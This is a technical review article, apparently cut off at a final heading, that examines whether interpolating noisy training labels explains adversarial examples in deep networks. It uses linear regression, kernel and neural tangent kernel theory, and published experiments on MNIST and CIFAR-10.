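# Does interpolation theory explain adversarial examples in deep networks?

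## What are adversarial examples and interpolation, and what must an explanation account for?

A deep neural network is a mathematical function with a great many adjustable numbers, called parameters, which a training procedure tunes until the function's outputs match a set of labelled examples. These networks can sort photographs, transcribe speech and write text, and they are often very accurate on ordinary inputs. But someone who knows how a network computes its answer can usually make it give a wrong one by changing the input too slightly for a person to notice. An adversarial example is an input changed slightly, on purpose, so that a model gets it wrong although a person would not.

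*The Surprising Harmfulness of Benign Overfitting for Adversarial Robustness* (Hao and Zhang, 2024) traces adversarial examples to work on linear classifiers in 2004 and, for deep networks, to a 2013 paper by Christian Szegedy and colleagues. Szegedy's group took a test image and searched for the tiny change that would raise the network's error the most. The change was invisible, and they could use it to push the network towards almost any answer. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced a method that needed less computation. They worked out whether raising or lowering each pixel value in a photograph would increase the error of GoogLeNet, an image classifier. They then moved every value in the direction that increased the error, by the smallest step an 8-bit image can record, and this changed the label GoogLeNet gave the photograph.

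Tiny changes to many pixels can add up to a large change in a model's output. Suppose a model multiplies each of n pixel values by a weight and adds up the products, and the weights have average size m. If an attacker moves every value by ε in its harmful direction, the total shifts by ε × m × n, which grows with the number of pixels even though each pixel changes by only ε. Goodfellow and colleagues offered this calculation as an alternative to the earliest guesses, which had blamed extreme nonlinearity and overfitting. It shows that a linear model can be fragile, but whether a given model is fragile depends on the weights it has learned, and therefore on its training data.

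### Budgets and risks

Every experiment fixes a perturbation budget, the largest change the attacker may make. An ℓ∞ budget caps the change to each input value. An ℓ2 budget caps the length of the perturbation, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, has 3,072 colour values per image, and the usual ℓ∞ budget is 8/255, or about 0.031 on a scale from 0 to 1. Changing every value by 8/255 gives a perturbation of ℓ2 length 1.74. An ℓ2 budget of 1.74 would also let the attacker turn a single black pixel white and leave the rest of the image unchanged, which the ℓ∞ budget forbids. A theorem about one kind of budget therefore needs translation before it applies to experiments with the other.

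Hao and Zhang define the two kinds of error for models that predict a number. Write f for the trained model, g for the true relation, δ for the perturbation, α for the budget and E for the average over new inputs:

standard risk = E[ (f(x) − g(x))² ]

adversarial risk = E[ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ α of (f(x + δ) − g(x))² ]

The two formulas give the same value when the budget is zero. The second compares the model's answer on the altered input with the right answer for the original input, which is fair as long as the budget is too small to change the right answer. For classifiers, *How benign is benign overfitting?* (Sanyal, Dokania and colleagues, 2020) replaces the squared error with an adversarial error, defined as the probability that some point within the budget gets the wrong label.

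Nobody can compute that maximum exactly for a large network. *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (Gilmer, Metz and colleagues, 2018) points out that finding the nearest error is NP-hard in general, so no known method does it efficiently in every case. Experimenters instead run the strongest attack they have and report robust accuracy, the share of test inputs that the model still classifies correctly. This figure is an upper bound, because a better attack can lower it but never raise it.

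### Fitting every label, wrong ones included

Interpolation means fitting every training label exactly or almost exactly, including the wrong ones. Deep networks do this easily. Sanyal and colleagues assigned random labels to 15% of the 60,000 handwritten digits in the MNIST training set, then trained an ordinary convolutional network that reached 100% accuracy on those labels. A digit's shape doesn't predict a random label, so the network must have memorized the randomly labeled digits individually.

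Suppose ten dots on graph paper lie roughly along a gentle slope, except for one plotted far too high by mistake. A straight line has two adjustable numbers and misses most of the dots. A curve with a hundred adjustable numbers can pass through all ten in infinitely many ways. One such curve follows the slope except for a very thin spike at the stray dot. Another swings up and down between every pair of neighbouring dots. Both curves fit the dots exactly, so the dots alone give no reason to prefer either.

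A model is overparameterized if it has more adjustable parameters than it needs to fit the training data exactly. Many different solutions then fit the data, and the training method determines which one the model ends up with. The method's tendency to reach one kind of solution rather than another is called its implicit bias. In linear regression, the solution is usually the minimum-norm interpolator, which is the shortest parameter vector that fits the data exactly.

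Large models often interpolate noisy data and still predict new, unattacked data almost optimally, despite the textbook advice never to fit noisy data this closely. This is known as benign overfitting. The spiky curve gives some idea of how it happens. A new point drawn at random almost never lands under the spike, so the average error stays small. But an attacker can start just beside the spike and shift the point slightly sideways, which moves the prediction to the top of the spike.

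This example illustrates the noise-fitting explanation of adversarial examples and its main difficulty. On graph paper, only inputs close to the stray dot are vulnerable, but in real networks most inputs have an adversarial example nearby. A noise-based explanation therefore has to show how a limited number of wrong labels can make inputs vulnerable throughout the input space.

### Two claims that sound alike

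The claim that interpolating noise causes fragility is different from the claim that training happens to arrive at a fragile solution among those that interpolate. The two claims have different proofs and call for different remedies.

Hao and Zhang study linear regression in a setting where the true relation is robust. They prove that as the training set grows, the standard risk of the minimum-norm interpolator falls to zero while its adversarial risk grows without limit, provided the label noise is not too small. Without the noise, the same interpolator is robust, so the noise must cause the vulnerability. A different interpolator would not have helped, because the harm an ℓ2 attacker can do to a linear model grows with the length of its parameter vector, and the minimum-norm interpolator already has the shortest one of any interpolator.

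In *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks*, Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2022) study datasets that are small relative to the number of input dimensions. They construct a two-layer network that fits every training label and that no small perturbation of a training input can fool. They then prove that gradient training, if it fits the data, converges to a different network, which also fits every label but which a small perturbation can fool. The proof doesn't rely on noise, so it applies even when every label is correct.

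If label noise causes adversarial examples, the way to fix them is to clean the labels or stop the model from memorizing the noisy ones. Clean labels would not help if the cause is implicit bias, and the training method would have to change instead. Both causes could also operate at once, as Sanyal and colleagues think they do. They identify memorizing label noise as one cause of fragility, but report that removing noisy labels alone does not make a network robust.

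### Six facts to explain

Experiments on trained networks have turned up six regularities that any candidate explanation has to meet.

1. Networks can be fragile on cleanly labelled data: Gilmer and colleagues trained one on points whose labels follow a geometric rule, and found errors close to typical points although it had made none on 20 million random test points.
2. The perturbations are far smaller than the distance between classes: Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, found no two CIFAR-10 training images with different labels closer than 0.212 in ℓ∞ distance, against the usual budget of 0.031.
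3. Adversarial examples transfer: Goodfellow and colleagues describe how models with different architectures, trained on different subsets of the data, often misclassify the same one.
4. A single perturbation can work on many inputs: Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, changed a network's label on more than three quarters of a large set of photographs by adding the same faint pattern to each.
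5. Perturbations carry information about classes: Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, trained a network on images whose labels matched only the perturbation, and it did well on ordinary test images.
6. Adversarial training, which means training on inputs perturbed to be as hard as possible within the budget, repairs the damage only in part: it cut Goodfellow and colleagues' error rate on attacked MNIST digits from 89.4% to 17.9%.

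Gilmer and colleagues trained a network on 50 million distinct points from two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, one of radius 1 and the other of radius 1.3. Each point's label records which sphere it lies on, so no label can be wrong. *Bayesian Adversarial Spheres* (2018) uses the same data for this reason, to study overfitting without noise. When Gilmer and colleagues searched along the inner sphere for mistakes, they found them at an average ℓ2 distance of only 0.18 from the starting points, while the closest pair among 10,000 random points on that sphere was 1.25 apart. The result shows that a network can be fragile with no noise to fit. It does not show that fragility is inevitable, because spheres are very different from photographs and a simpler network with the same training made no errors.

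In the four image datasets that Yang and colleagues measured, the classes are far enough apart for a classifier to be both robust and accurate, so class overlap does not explain adversarial examples. After they set aside a handful of duplicates and very noisy images, the smallest gap between differently labelled training images ranged from 3 times the usual perturbation budget, for photographs of house numbers, to 36 times, for a subset of ImageNet. If every two classes are at least twice the budget apart, a classifier can be robust and perfectly accurate by assigning each input to the class with the closest member. An attacker who moves an image less than half the gap cannot bring it nearer to the wrong class than to its own. The proof does not show how to train such a classifier, because it assumes that every possible member of each class is known, while a real training set holds only a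 sample.

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues built their universal perturbation by going through 10,000 training images one at a time. Whenever the pattern built so far failed to change an image's label, they computed the smallest extra change that would move that image across the network's decision boundary and added it to the pattern. They then trimmed the pattern so that it changed no colour value by more than 10 units, in images whose largest value is typically about 250. On 50,000 photographs not used to build it, the finished pattern changed between 77.8% and 93.7% of labels, depending on which of six networks they attacked. They counted every changed label, including those of images the network had already misclassified. A pattern built for one network also changed between 39% and 74% of another network's labels.

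These two facts raise different problems for the noise-fitting explanation. If each input were vulnerable because of the nearest mislabelled example, the direction that fools the model should differ from input to input, and one pattern should not work on nearly all of them. A linear model avoids this problem because its most sensitive direction is the same for every input. Transfer looks harder to explain. Models trained on the same data have memorized the same wrong labels and might well share weak spots, but models trained on different subsets have memorized different wrong labels, and it is not obvious why their weak spots should coincide.

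As a control for adversarial training, Goodfellow and colleagues also trained networks on digits with random noise of the same size as the attack. The error rate under attack stayed at 86.2% for one kind of noise and 90.4% for another. So training on random noise is nearly useless against the attack, and the benefit of adversarial training comes from training on the worst inputs. The 17.9% error rate that remained after adversarial training was measured against a quick, single-step attack, and an attack with more steps might have raised it. These figures are from 2014 and an easy dataset, so they don't show how well defences work today.

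### Two tests

One way to test the noise-fitting explanation is to prevent a network from interpolating noisy labels and check whether it is still fragile. A researcher can train on clean labels, stop training before the network memorizes the wrong ones, or supply more data than the network can fit, and then attack the trained network. If it is as fragile as before, fitting noise was not necessary for fragility. If it is more robust but can still be fooled, fitting noise was one contributor among several. Full robustness would be good evidence for the explanation but not proof, because interventions such as early stopping change more than which labels the network memorizes.

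The converse test is whether a model can interpolate and still be robust. If it can, interpolation is not sufficient for fragility, which must depend partly on which interpolating solution is chosen. A classifier that copies the label of the nearest training image fits all of CIFAR-10 exactly, and by Yang and colleagues' measurements no ℓ∞ perturbation smaller than 0.106, more than three times the usual budget, can fool it on a training image. This holds even though Sanyal and colleagues found that some CIFAR-10 labels are wrong. But the guarantee covers only training images, and the classifier may mislabel a new photograph even without an attack. The test is therefore informative only for new inputs and for models that are accurate on them. When the labels are noisy, the answer depends largely on how close a typical new input lies to a mislabelled training input.

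## How does fitting noise make a linear model fragile?

A linear model applies the same weights to every input, so adjusting them to fit one wrong label changes its predictions for all other inputs too, whereas a flexible curve can fit a stray point with a thin spike and stay the same elsewhere. The changes to the linear model's predictions are usually too small to matter, but an attacker who knows the weights can make them large on any input.

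### The worst case for a linear predictor

Write θ for the true weights and θ̂ for the weights that training finds. The right answer for an input x is x·θ, and the model's answer is x·θ̂. When an attacker adds a perturbation δ, the model's error becomes

(x + δ)·θ̂ − x·θ = x·(θ̂ − θ) + δ·θ̂

The first term on the right is the error the model would have made without an attack, and the second is the shift the attacker causes. Under an ℓ2 budget α, the largest possible shift is α‖θ̂‖, where ‖θ̂‖ is the length of the weight vector. The attacker gets it by pushing the input straight along θ̂ or straight against it. One of these two directions adds to the existing error, so the worst squared error is

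(|x·(θ̂ − θ)| + α‖θ̂‖)²

In an accurate model the first term is small, which leaves α‖θ̂‖. Hao and Zhang expand the square, average it over inputs, and find that the adversarial risk is at least the standard risk plus α²‖θ̂‖², and at most twice that sum. An attacker can also shift the true function's output by α‖θ‖, so fitting noise does harm to the extent that it makes θ̂ longer than θ.

### Where the noise goes

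Suppose the inputs vary strongly in one direction, which determines the answer, and weakly in many others, which are unrelated to it. The signal direction has variance 1 and a true weight of 1. The other p = 1,000,000 directions share a total variance of S = 10, so each has a variance of 0.00001, and their true weights are all zero. There are n = 1,000 training examples, and each label is the signal plus a random error with variance σ² = 0.1.

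Each of these million directions is faint, but together they account for 10 of the inputs' average squared length of 11. The faint parts of two different inputs are almost exactly perpendicular, as random vectors in a million dimensions nearly always are, so the model can fit each label's error separately. If one example's label is too high by ε, the model can add ε/S times that example's faint part to its weights. This raises the prediction for that example by ε and hardly changes the predictions for the other 999.

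The minimum-norm interpolator does almost exactly this for all 1,000 examples. The additions have an average squared length of σ²/S = 0.01. Because they are almost perpendicular, their squared lengths add up, and the noise contributes nσ²/S = 10 to ‖θ̂‖².

The same additions have almost no effect on a new input, because its faint part is nearly perpendicular to all 1,000 of the stored ones, and the small overlaps have random signs and mostly cancel. The additions contribute an average squared error of nσ²/p = 0.0001. The interpolator also gives the signal a weight of about 0.99 instead of the true 1, because fitting a little of the signal through the faint directions slightly shortens the weight vector. The label noise disturbs the signal weight by about another 0.01. These two errors add about 0.0001 each, for an excess standard risk of about 0.0003.

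An attacker now perturbs each input by α = 0.3, about a tenth of a typical input's length. The last row of the table shows the same calculation with σ = 0.

| Predictor | Squared length of weights | Standard risk | Adversarial risk at α = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| True function | 1 | 0 | 0.09 |
| Minimum-norm interpolator, σ² = 0.1 | 11 | 0.0003 | about 1.0 |
| Minimum-norm interpolator, σ² = 0 | 0.99 | 0.0001 | 0.094 |

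With noisy labels, the attacker can shift any prediction by about 1.0, which is as much as the true answers typically vary between inputs. A random perturbation of the same length would shift it by about 0.001. With clean labels, the interpolator is almost as robust as the true function. The small gap comes almost entirely from the missing 0.01 of signal weight.

A limited number of wrong labels can therefore make every input vulnerable to the same pattern, θ̂ itself. This attack transfers poorly to a second model trained on 1,000 fresh examples. The second model has fitted different errors, so its faint weights are nearly perpendicular to those of the first, and the best attack on the first model shifts the second model's predictions by only about 0.09. If the two training sets share half their examples, the shift is about 0.5. Fitting noise in this linear model makes attacks transfer only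 to the extent that the training sets overlap, which is less than the transfer Goodfellow and colleagues described.

### The theorem and its conditions

In Hao and Zhang's first theorem, the same mechanism drives the minimum-norm interpolator's adversarial risk to infinity as the training set grows, while its standard risk falls to zero. The theorem assumes benign overfitting, which in their setting places four demands on the data:

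- The strong directions are few compared with n.
- The faint directions are many compared with n, with no handful of them dominating.
- The total faint variance S is small compared with n.
- The true function has almost no weight in the faint directions.

The theorem also requires the noise variance σ² to become large relative to S/n. In the worked example, S/n is 0.01 and σ² is ten times that.

The noise condition is easy to meet, even though it may seem to assume the conclusion because nσ²/S is exactly the squared length that fitting noise adds. If the noise level and the size of the true weights stay fixed, benign overfitting already makes S/n shrink to zero, and the condition follows.

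More data makes the problem worse, since every additional noisy label adds length. With 100,000 examples, 100 million faint directions and the same S, the standard risk in the example falls to about 0.0001 and the adversarial risk rises to about 90. Adding faint directions without adding data or variance improves ordinary predictions but leaves the extra length at 10. (The law of robustness, a separate theorem, concerns how many parameters a model needs if it is to fit noisy data smoothly.)

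Hao and Zhang explain the noiseless case geometrically. When the labels contain no noise, the shortest weight vector that fits them is the projection of θ onto the space spanned by the training inputs. A projection is never longer than the original vector, so an attacker can't shift the interpolator's predictions further than those of the true function. They also prove an analogue of their first theorem for very wide two-layer networks in the neural tangent kernel regime.

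Peng and Yang (2026), in *On damage of interpolation to adversarial robustness in regression*, object that such results depend heavily on the data distribution and on the linear model, and that a theorem about one interpolator doesn't rule out a more robust one. The second objection has little force for linear models under an ℓ2 budget, because no other interpolator has a shorter weight vector than the minimum-norm one. It matters for nonlinear models, which can fit a label by changing their predictions only near that data point.

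### Can regularization remove the harm?

Ridge regression is the usual remedy for long weight vectors. It minimizes the average squared error on the training data plus a penalty λ‖θ̂‖², so it no longer fits every label. In the worked example, setting λ = 0.03 lowers the adversarial risk from about 1.0 to 0.17. The standard risk rises about fivefold, to 0.0016, because the penalty also shrinks the weight on the signal.

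Hao and Zhang's second theorem shows that, under further conditions, no choice of λ avoids such a trade-off. For every λ, the sum of two ratios tends to infinity as n grows. The first is the ridge estimator's adversarial risk divided by α², and the second is its standard risk divided by the product of ‖θ‖² and the interpolator's standard risk. The further conditions are that the variances of the directions and the true weights both fall off slowly, and that the noise isn't large enough to obscure the signal.

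The theorem compares the standard risk of ridge regression with that of the interpolator, which itself tends to zero. It does not rule out a penalty that keeps the adversarial risk bounded while the standard risk also falls to zero, but more slowly. Someone who cares about attacks might accept a standard risk of 0.0016 instead of 0.0003.

Hao and Zhang also say that the trade-off disappears when the variances or the true weights fall off quickly, because a model can then keep the few important directions, discard the rest, and be both accurate and robust. The worked example is such a case because all of its signal lies in one direction. A regression on that direction alone has a standard risk of about 0.0001 and an adversarial risk of about 0.09. Hao and Zhang point out that in practice nobody knows where to set the cutoff between the directions to keep and those to discard.

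Adversarial training doesn't automatically help either. In *Regularization properties of adversarially-trained linear regression*, Ribeiro, Bach and colleagues (2023) prove that when a linear model has more parameters than data points, adversarial training against attacks shorter than a certain threshold returns exactly the minimum-norm interpolator. Missing a label slightly raises the training loss in proportion to the attack length, while shortening the weights lowers it in proportion to the length squared. When the attacks are short enough, the increase outweighs the reduction, so the loss is lowest when the model fits every label. In the worked example, with normally distributed errors, the threshold is about 0.03. A model trained against attacks of length 0.02 would be the same fragile interpolator, no more robust to attacks of length 0.3. Above the threshold, the trained model no longer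 fits the labels exactly, and adversarial training begins to resemble ridge regression.

### Small changes to every coordinate

The results so far assume an ℓ2 budget, but many experiments on images use an ℓ∞ budget. Ribeiro and Schön (2022) show in *Overparameterized Linear Regression under Adversarial Attacks* that the same formula holds for an ℓ∞ budget if the sum of the absolute weights replaces the length ‖θ̂‖. This sum can be much larger than the length. A million weights of 0.001 have the same length as a single weight of 1, but they sum to 1,000.

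In the worked example, an ℓ∞ budget of 0.0003 allows a change of ℓ2 length 0.3 when the attacker spreads it evenly over all coordinates. This attack can shift the true function by only 0.0003, because the function depends on one coordinate, but it can shift the interpolator of noisy labels by about 0.76. The interpolator of clean labels, which was as robust as the true function under the ℓ2 budget, shifts by about 0.024, which is small but 80 times the shift of the true function. This happens because the projection leaves a tiny weight on each of a million irrelevant coordinates. Although these weights barely change the vector's length, they greatly increase the sum of its absolute values, which determines the shift under an ℓ∞ budget. Hao and Zhang's remark that clean labels give a robust interpolator therefore depends on measuring the budget in ℓ2.

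Ribeiro and Schön also give an example of ℓ∞ fragility without fitted noise. Each of m input features carries a weak signal about the answer, and the best predictor, derived from the true distribution rather than a training set, averages them with a weight of 1/√m on each. Its standard risk is 1/m, which approaches zero as m grows, and its weight vector always has length 1. But its weights sum to √m, so its adversarial risk under a fixed ℓ∞ budget grows in proportion to m.

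In their simulations with a minimum-norm model, the features were noisy measurements of a few hidden variables. Adding features improved ordinary predictions and robustness to ℓ2 attacks, but robustness to ℓ∞ attacks kept getting worse. Whether noise causes fragility in a linear model can therefore depend on which norm limits the attack.

### A cost of interpolation without noise

*Interpolation can hurt robust generalization even when there is no noise* (2021) seems to contradict Hao and Zhang directly. Donhauser, Ţifrea and colleagues study inputs that vary equally in all directions and have noiseless labels, with the number of dimensions a fixed multiple of the number of training examples. They allow only perturbations perpendicular to the true weight vector, which don't change the true function's output. They prove a formula for the adversarial risk of ridge regression in this setting,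 and it shows that a positive penalty gives lower risk than interpolation.

The estimator here puts too little weight on the true direction and some weight on irrelevant directions. Without an attack, these two errors count equally, and interpolating is best. An attacker can exploit only the weight on irrelevant directions, so that error counts for more under attack. Raising the penalty shrinks that error faster than it increases the other, so some penalty above zero is best.

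With four dimensions per training example, a true weight vector of length 1 and an attack budget of 0.4, the formula gives an adversarial risk of about 1.02 for the interpolator and about 0.96 for the best ridge estimator. A model that always predicts zero has a risk of exactly 1.

These figures also show why the two papers don't conflict. Hao and Zhang compare the noiseless interpolator with the true function and find that its weight norm is no larger. Donhauser and colleagues compare the same interpolator with regularized estimators and find that some of them do better. Their data have four dimensions per example and no strong direction, so the interpolator captures only a quarter of the true weight. Its standard risk is 0.75, which means the overfitting isn't benign even without an attack. Under Hao and Zhang's conditions, the interpolator nearly matches the true function, so a penalty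 can improve it little. Interpolating clean labels raises the risk by about 6% in Donhauser and colleagues' setting, whereas interpolating noisy ones multiplies the adversarial risk elevenfold in the worked example and without limit in the theorem.

Donhauser and colleagues find a similar harm in classification. They adversarially trained a linear classifier on clean labels under an ℓ∞ budget, with eight times as many dimensions as training examples. Long after the classifier had fitted every perturbed training example, further training made it worse on new inputs, with and without an attack. Stopping early or adding a ridge penalty prevented this.

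The training perturbations pushed about 8% of the training points across the true boundary between the classes, which could have reintroduced noise. Donhauser and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with perturbations that couldn't push points across it, and the result was nearly the same. They tentatively suggest that a classifier has to spread its weights over many coordinates to keep every training example at a safe distance from its own boundary, and that this makes it more vulnerable to ℓ∞ attacks.

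They also flipped some of the training labels. A moderate share of wrong labels made the unpenalized classifier more robust, once there were too many for it to fit every perturbed example and it stopped interpolating. A well-chosen ridge penalty still did better, and they don't recommend wrong labels as a defence. But the experiment shows that more label noise doesn't always make a model less robust. The harm comes from fitting the noise, so a model that can't fit it may avoid the harm.

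### When a linear classifier can fit noise safely

Chen, Cao and Gu (2023) prove in *Benign Overfitting in Adversarially Robust Linear Classification* that fitting noise need not be harmful. Their inputs form two clusters in d dimensions, centred at μ and −μ, with random scatter in every direction. A small share η of the labels is wrong. They adversarially train a linear classifier until it fits every training label, including the wrong ones. As d grows, the classifier's error rate on new data tends to η, both with and without an attack. No classifier can do much better, because the new data contain the same share of wrong labels.

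The result differs from Hao and Zhang's partly because a classifier fails only when its score changes sign, so an attack that would ruin a numerical prediction may leave the classification correct. The other reason is the scatter, which Chen and colleagues assume has substantial variance on average across the coordinates. They also assume that d is larger than n². The quantity corresponding to S is then of order d, and the ratio n/S, which determined the extra length in regression, shrinks towards zero. Each input has such a large component in the irrelevant directions that fitting its label takes very little weight.

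Ribeiro and Schön's regression formula shows the same effect. When the inputs have variance 1 in all m directions, noise adds about σ²/(m/n − 1) to the squared length of the weights, and this contribution shrinks as m grows. But they also show that rescaling the inputs to keep their typical length constant as m grows makes the noise contribution approach nσ² instead. This rescaling is equivalent to letting the attacker's budget grow with the length of the input.

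Chen and colleagues' attack budget is small by this standard. It must stay below a constant, while the distance between the clusters must grow faster than the fourth root of d. Their simulations used 50 training examples, 10% of them mislabelled, and up to 2,500 dimensions. With ‖μ‖ = d^0.3, the error under an ℓ2 attack of 0.1 fell steadily towards 10%. At 2,500 dimensions the two centres are about 21 apart, roughly 200 times the budget. When the separation grew more slowly, as d^0.2, the error fell at first and then rose again. The theorem shows that a linear classifier can fit wrong labels and stay robust when the classes are very far apart relative to the attack. Photographs have much less separation relative to the attack, judging by the class gaps Yang and colleagues measured, though those are ℓ∞ distances.

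Chen and colleagues also tested their theory on real images. They fitted a mixture of Gaussian clusters to CIFAR-10, kept only the photographs to which the mixture assigned high probability, and adversarially trained a deep network on them. Prolonged training damaged robustness much less than on the full dataset, and almost not at all for the pair of aeroplanes and cars. They take this as partial support. But the filter also removes unusual photographs, which may be the ones a network has to memorize, so the result doesn't show whether the shape of the clusters or the absence of unusual examples made the difference.

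## Do kernel results carry over to networks that learn their own features?

A deep network is nonlinear in both its inputs and its weights. But a very wide network can fit its training data while its weights stay close to their random starting values, and near those values its output is almost a linear function of the weights. The theory of linear interpolators then applies, except that the model is linear in a large set of fixed features computed from the input rather than in the input itself.

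### From a wide network to a linear model

Take a two-layer network that adds up the outputs of m hidden neurons and divides the total by √m. If training shifts each neuron's output by about 1/√m in the helpful direction, the network's output changes by m × 1/√m × 1/√m = 1. So the wider the network, the less each neuron has to change to fit the same labels. When m is very large, a first-order approximation around the starting weights w₀ is almost exact:

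f(x; w) ≈ f(x; w₀) + φ(x)·(w − w₀)

Here φ(x) lists how fast the output changes with each weight, measured at w₀. These slopes act as features of the input. The neural tangent kernel (NTK), K(x, x′) = φ(x)·φ(x′), measures how similar the features of two inputs are. The architecture and the random initial weights determine the features, and training changes only how the network combines them, which researchers call lazy training. A network learns features when φ changes substantially during training.

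In a lazy network, gradient descent with a small step size moves the weights only along the features of the training examples. Hao and Zhang show that it therefore converges to the shortest weight change w − w₀ that fits every label, so the network is a minimum-norm interpolator. But an attacker changes the pixels x rather than the features φ(x). A perturbation of small length α can shift the output by about α times the steepness of f at that input. This steepness is ‖θ̂‖ everywhere in a linear model, but it varies in a lazy network because φ is a nonlinear function of x.

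### Hao and Zhang's theorem for wide networks

Hao and Zhang study a two-layer network of ReLU neurons, which pass positive values through unchanged and replace negative ones with zero. They assume that the labels come from a linearized network with weights near w₀, plus noise of fixed variance σ². As the number n of training examples grows, the standard risk tends to zero and the adversarial risk grows without limit. Up to a constant factor, the adversarial risk is at least

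α²σ² × nS/l²

where l is the total variance of the inputs and S is the part of it in the faint directions. If the faint directions hold nearly all the variance, this becomes α²σ²n/S, the same expression as in the linear model.

The theorem holds in a limit, so no single dataset strictly satisfies or violates its conditions. But they can be compared with CIFAR-10, if the variance of the strongest direction is set to 1:

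| Condition | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|
| Many more input dimensions than training examples | 3,072 dimensions, 50,000 images |
| Many more neurons than the square of the input dimension | The square is about 9.4 million |
| Total variance l much larger than n^(3/4) | n^(3/4) is about 3,300, and l is at most 3,072 |

A researcher could in principle build a wide enough network, though even 9.4 million neurons would need about 29 billion weights. CIFAR-10 is far from meeting the other two conditions, which concern the data. Its total variance would be too small even if all 3,072 directions varied equally, and in photographs a few directions, such as overall brightness, account for much of the variance. Hao and Zhang give an example with n² input dimensions and eⁿ neurons to show that their conditions are compatible.

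The guarantee of good ordinary predictions is also weak at realistic sample sizes. The bound on the standard risk contains a term proportional to σ²/n^(1/8). With 50,000 examples, σ²/n^(1/8) is 0.26σ², and halving it requires 256 times as much data.

These conditions are sufficient for the result but may not be necessary. Hao and Zhang leave open whether they can relax the requirement of more dimensions than examples. That requirement makes the problem tractable because different inputs are then nearly perpendicular, which makes the ReLU kernel close to a linear one. The theorem therefore covers only wide networks that behave much like linear models of the pixels.

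However, Hao and Zhang's theorem defines noise broadly, so σ² also includes any part of the true relation that the linearized network can't express. Fixed random features may express the content of photographs poorly, so a lazy network could have noise to fit even if every label were correct. A network that had learned suitable features would have less of this noise.

### Smooth functions with narrow spikes

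When there are many examples and few dimensions, a lazy ReLU network can't overfit benignly. *Mind the spikes* (Haas, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2023) proves this for data of any fixed dimension. If a function fits the training labels more closely than the true function does and is not much rougher than the minimum-norm interpolator, its excess standard risk is at least a constant times σ², however large the training set. Fitting one wrong label shifts the function in a region around that example with a volume of about 1/n, and n such regions make up a fixed share of the space. The proof also covers training that stops too late, and ridge penalties that are too weak, to prevent overfitting.

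Such a network predicts poorly even without an attack, so it is not a model for the networks we need to explain, which are accurate on ordinary inputs and fail only under attack.

Haas and colleagues restore benign overfitting by changing the kernel. They add a narrow spike of height ρ to a smooth kernel:

K(x, x′) = K_smooth(x, x′) + ρ × spike(x, x′)

The spike function equals 1 when the two inputs coincide and falls almost to zero at the distance between neighbouring training examples. It therefore adds ρ to each training example's similarity with itself and barely changes the similarities between different examples. A ridge penalty has the same effect on the calculation. On a new input the spikes vanish, so the model makes the same prediction as ridge regression with the smooth kernel. At a training input, the spike supplies the difference between that prediction and the label. Haas and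 colleagues prove that if ρ and the spike width shrink at suitable rates, the excess standard risk tends to zero even though the model fits every label.

They also built a neural version by adding a high-frequency sine wave with an amplitude of about 0.014 to the ReLU function. They trained two-layer networks with 20,000 neurons on 15 noisy points from a circle. The ordinary ReLU network fitted the points but predicted badly between them. The modified network fitted them with sharp spikes and had a nearly optimal test error.

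Haas and colleagues did not attack these models, but the construction implies that this kind of benign overfitting becomes vulnerable to attack as training data accumulate. Moving an input onto a training example changes the prediction by the error in that example's label. If the perturbation budget and input dimension are fixed, adding data puts more training examples within that budget, until almost every input has a badly wrong label nearby.

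Yang and colleagues found that CIFAR-10 images with different labels lie more than six times the usual ℓ∞ budget apart. A mislabelled cat is therefore at least that far from any correctly labelled cat. If new photographs are similarly far from the mislabelled ones, narrow spikes can't make them vulnerable. Fitting noise could then explain adversarial examples only through the long-range mechanism of the linear model, in which many fitted errors add up along one direction that an attacker can use from any input. In the linear worked example, this let the attacker shift the prediction by about three times the typical error in a single label.

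### Attacks computed before training

The lazy approximation gives a formula for the network's output throughout training. The formula contains only the training data and the kernel, so an attacker could use it to compute perturbations without seeing the trained weights. Tsilivis and Kempe (2022), in *What Can the Neural Tangent Kernel Tell Us About Adversarial Robustness?*, tested whether such perturbations fool real networks.

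The experiments used two-layer ReLU networks with 1,000 or 10,000 neurons, trained on MNIST and on the cars and aeroplanes of CIFAR-10 from three random starts for each dataset. The output weights stayed fixed, and training used a small step size for 100,000 passes through the data, which keeps the networks close to the lazy regime. The ℓ∞ limit on perturbations was 0.3 for MNIST and 8/255 for CIFAR-10. Throughout training, the kernel's prediction of the direction in which the loss rises fastest closely matched the direction measured on the network. Perturbations computed from the kernel lowered accuracy about as much as those computed from the network's own weights, and by the end of training both reduced robust accuracy to 0%.

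This is good evidence that a kernel model and a lazy network have the same vulnerabilities. It also explains why adversarial examples transfer between networks with different random starts. These networks shared an architecture and a training set, so they had almost the same kernel and were vulnerable in nearly the same directions. Tsilivis and Kempe suggest that similar kernels might also explain transfer between networks of different depth. Transfer between models trained on different subsets of the data remains unexplained, because the formula depends on the training labels.

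Tsilivis and Kempe did not vary the label noise, so their experiment doesn't test whether noise is responsible. Their analysis of the kernel points to another source of fragility. They split the kernel's prediction into parts, one for each eigenvector of the table of similarities between training examples. Each eigenvector is a pattern across the examples, and its eigenvalue measures how strongly the kernel represents that pattern. They then measured how well each part alone classified new images, with and without an attack.

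The parts of the kernel with the largest eigenvalues tended to stay accurate under attack. Many of the weaker parts predicted the class of ordinary images better than chance but failed under attack. In the linear worked example, the faint directions carried no information about the answer, so almost nothing but noise could give them weight. Here the weaker parts carry information about the class, so a model can learn to use them even when all its labels are correct.

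Tsilivis and Kempe also tried to make the kernel robust by keeping only the parts that best withstood attack. Hao and Zhang's remarks on linear models suggest that this should work if the few strong directions contain most of the signal. For cars and aeroplanes, it made the kernel somewhat more robust, with the best result at an intermediate number of parts. For the ten digit classes, no selection was both usefully accurate and robust, so discarding the fragile parts of a fixed kernel is not a general remedy.

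### When the kernel changes

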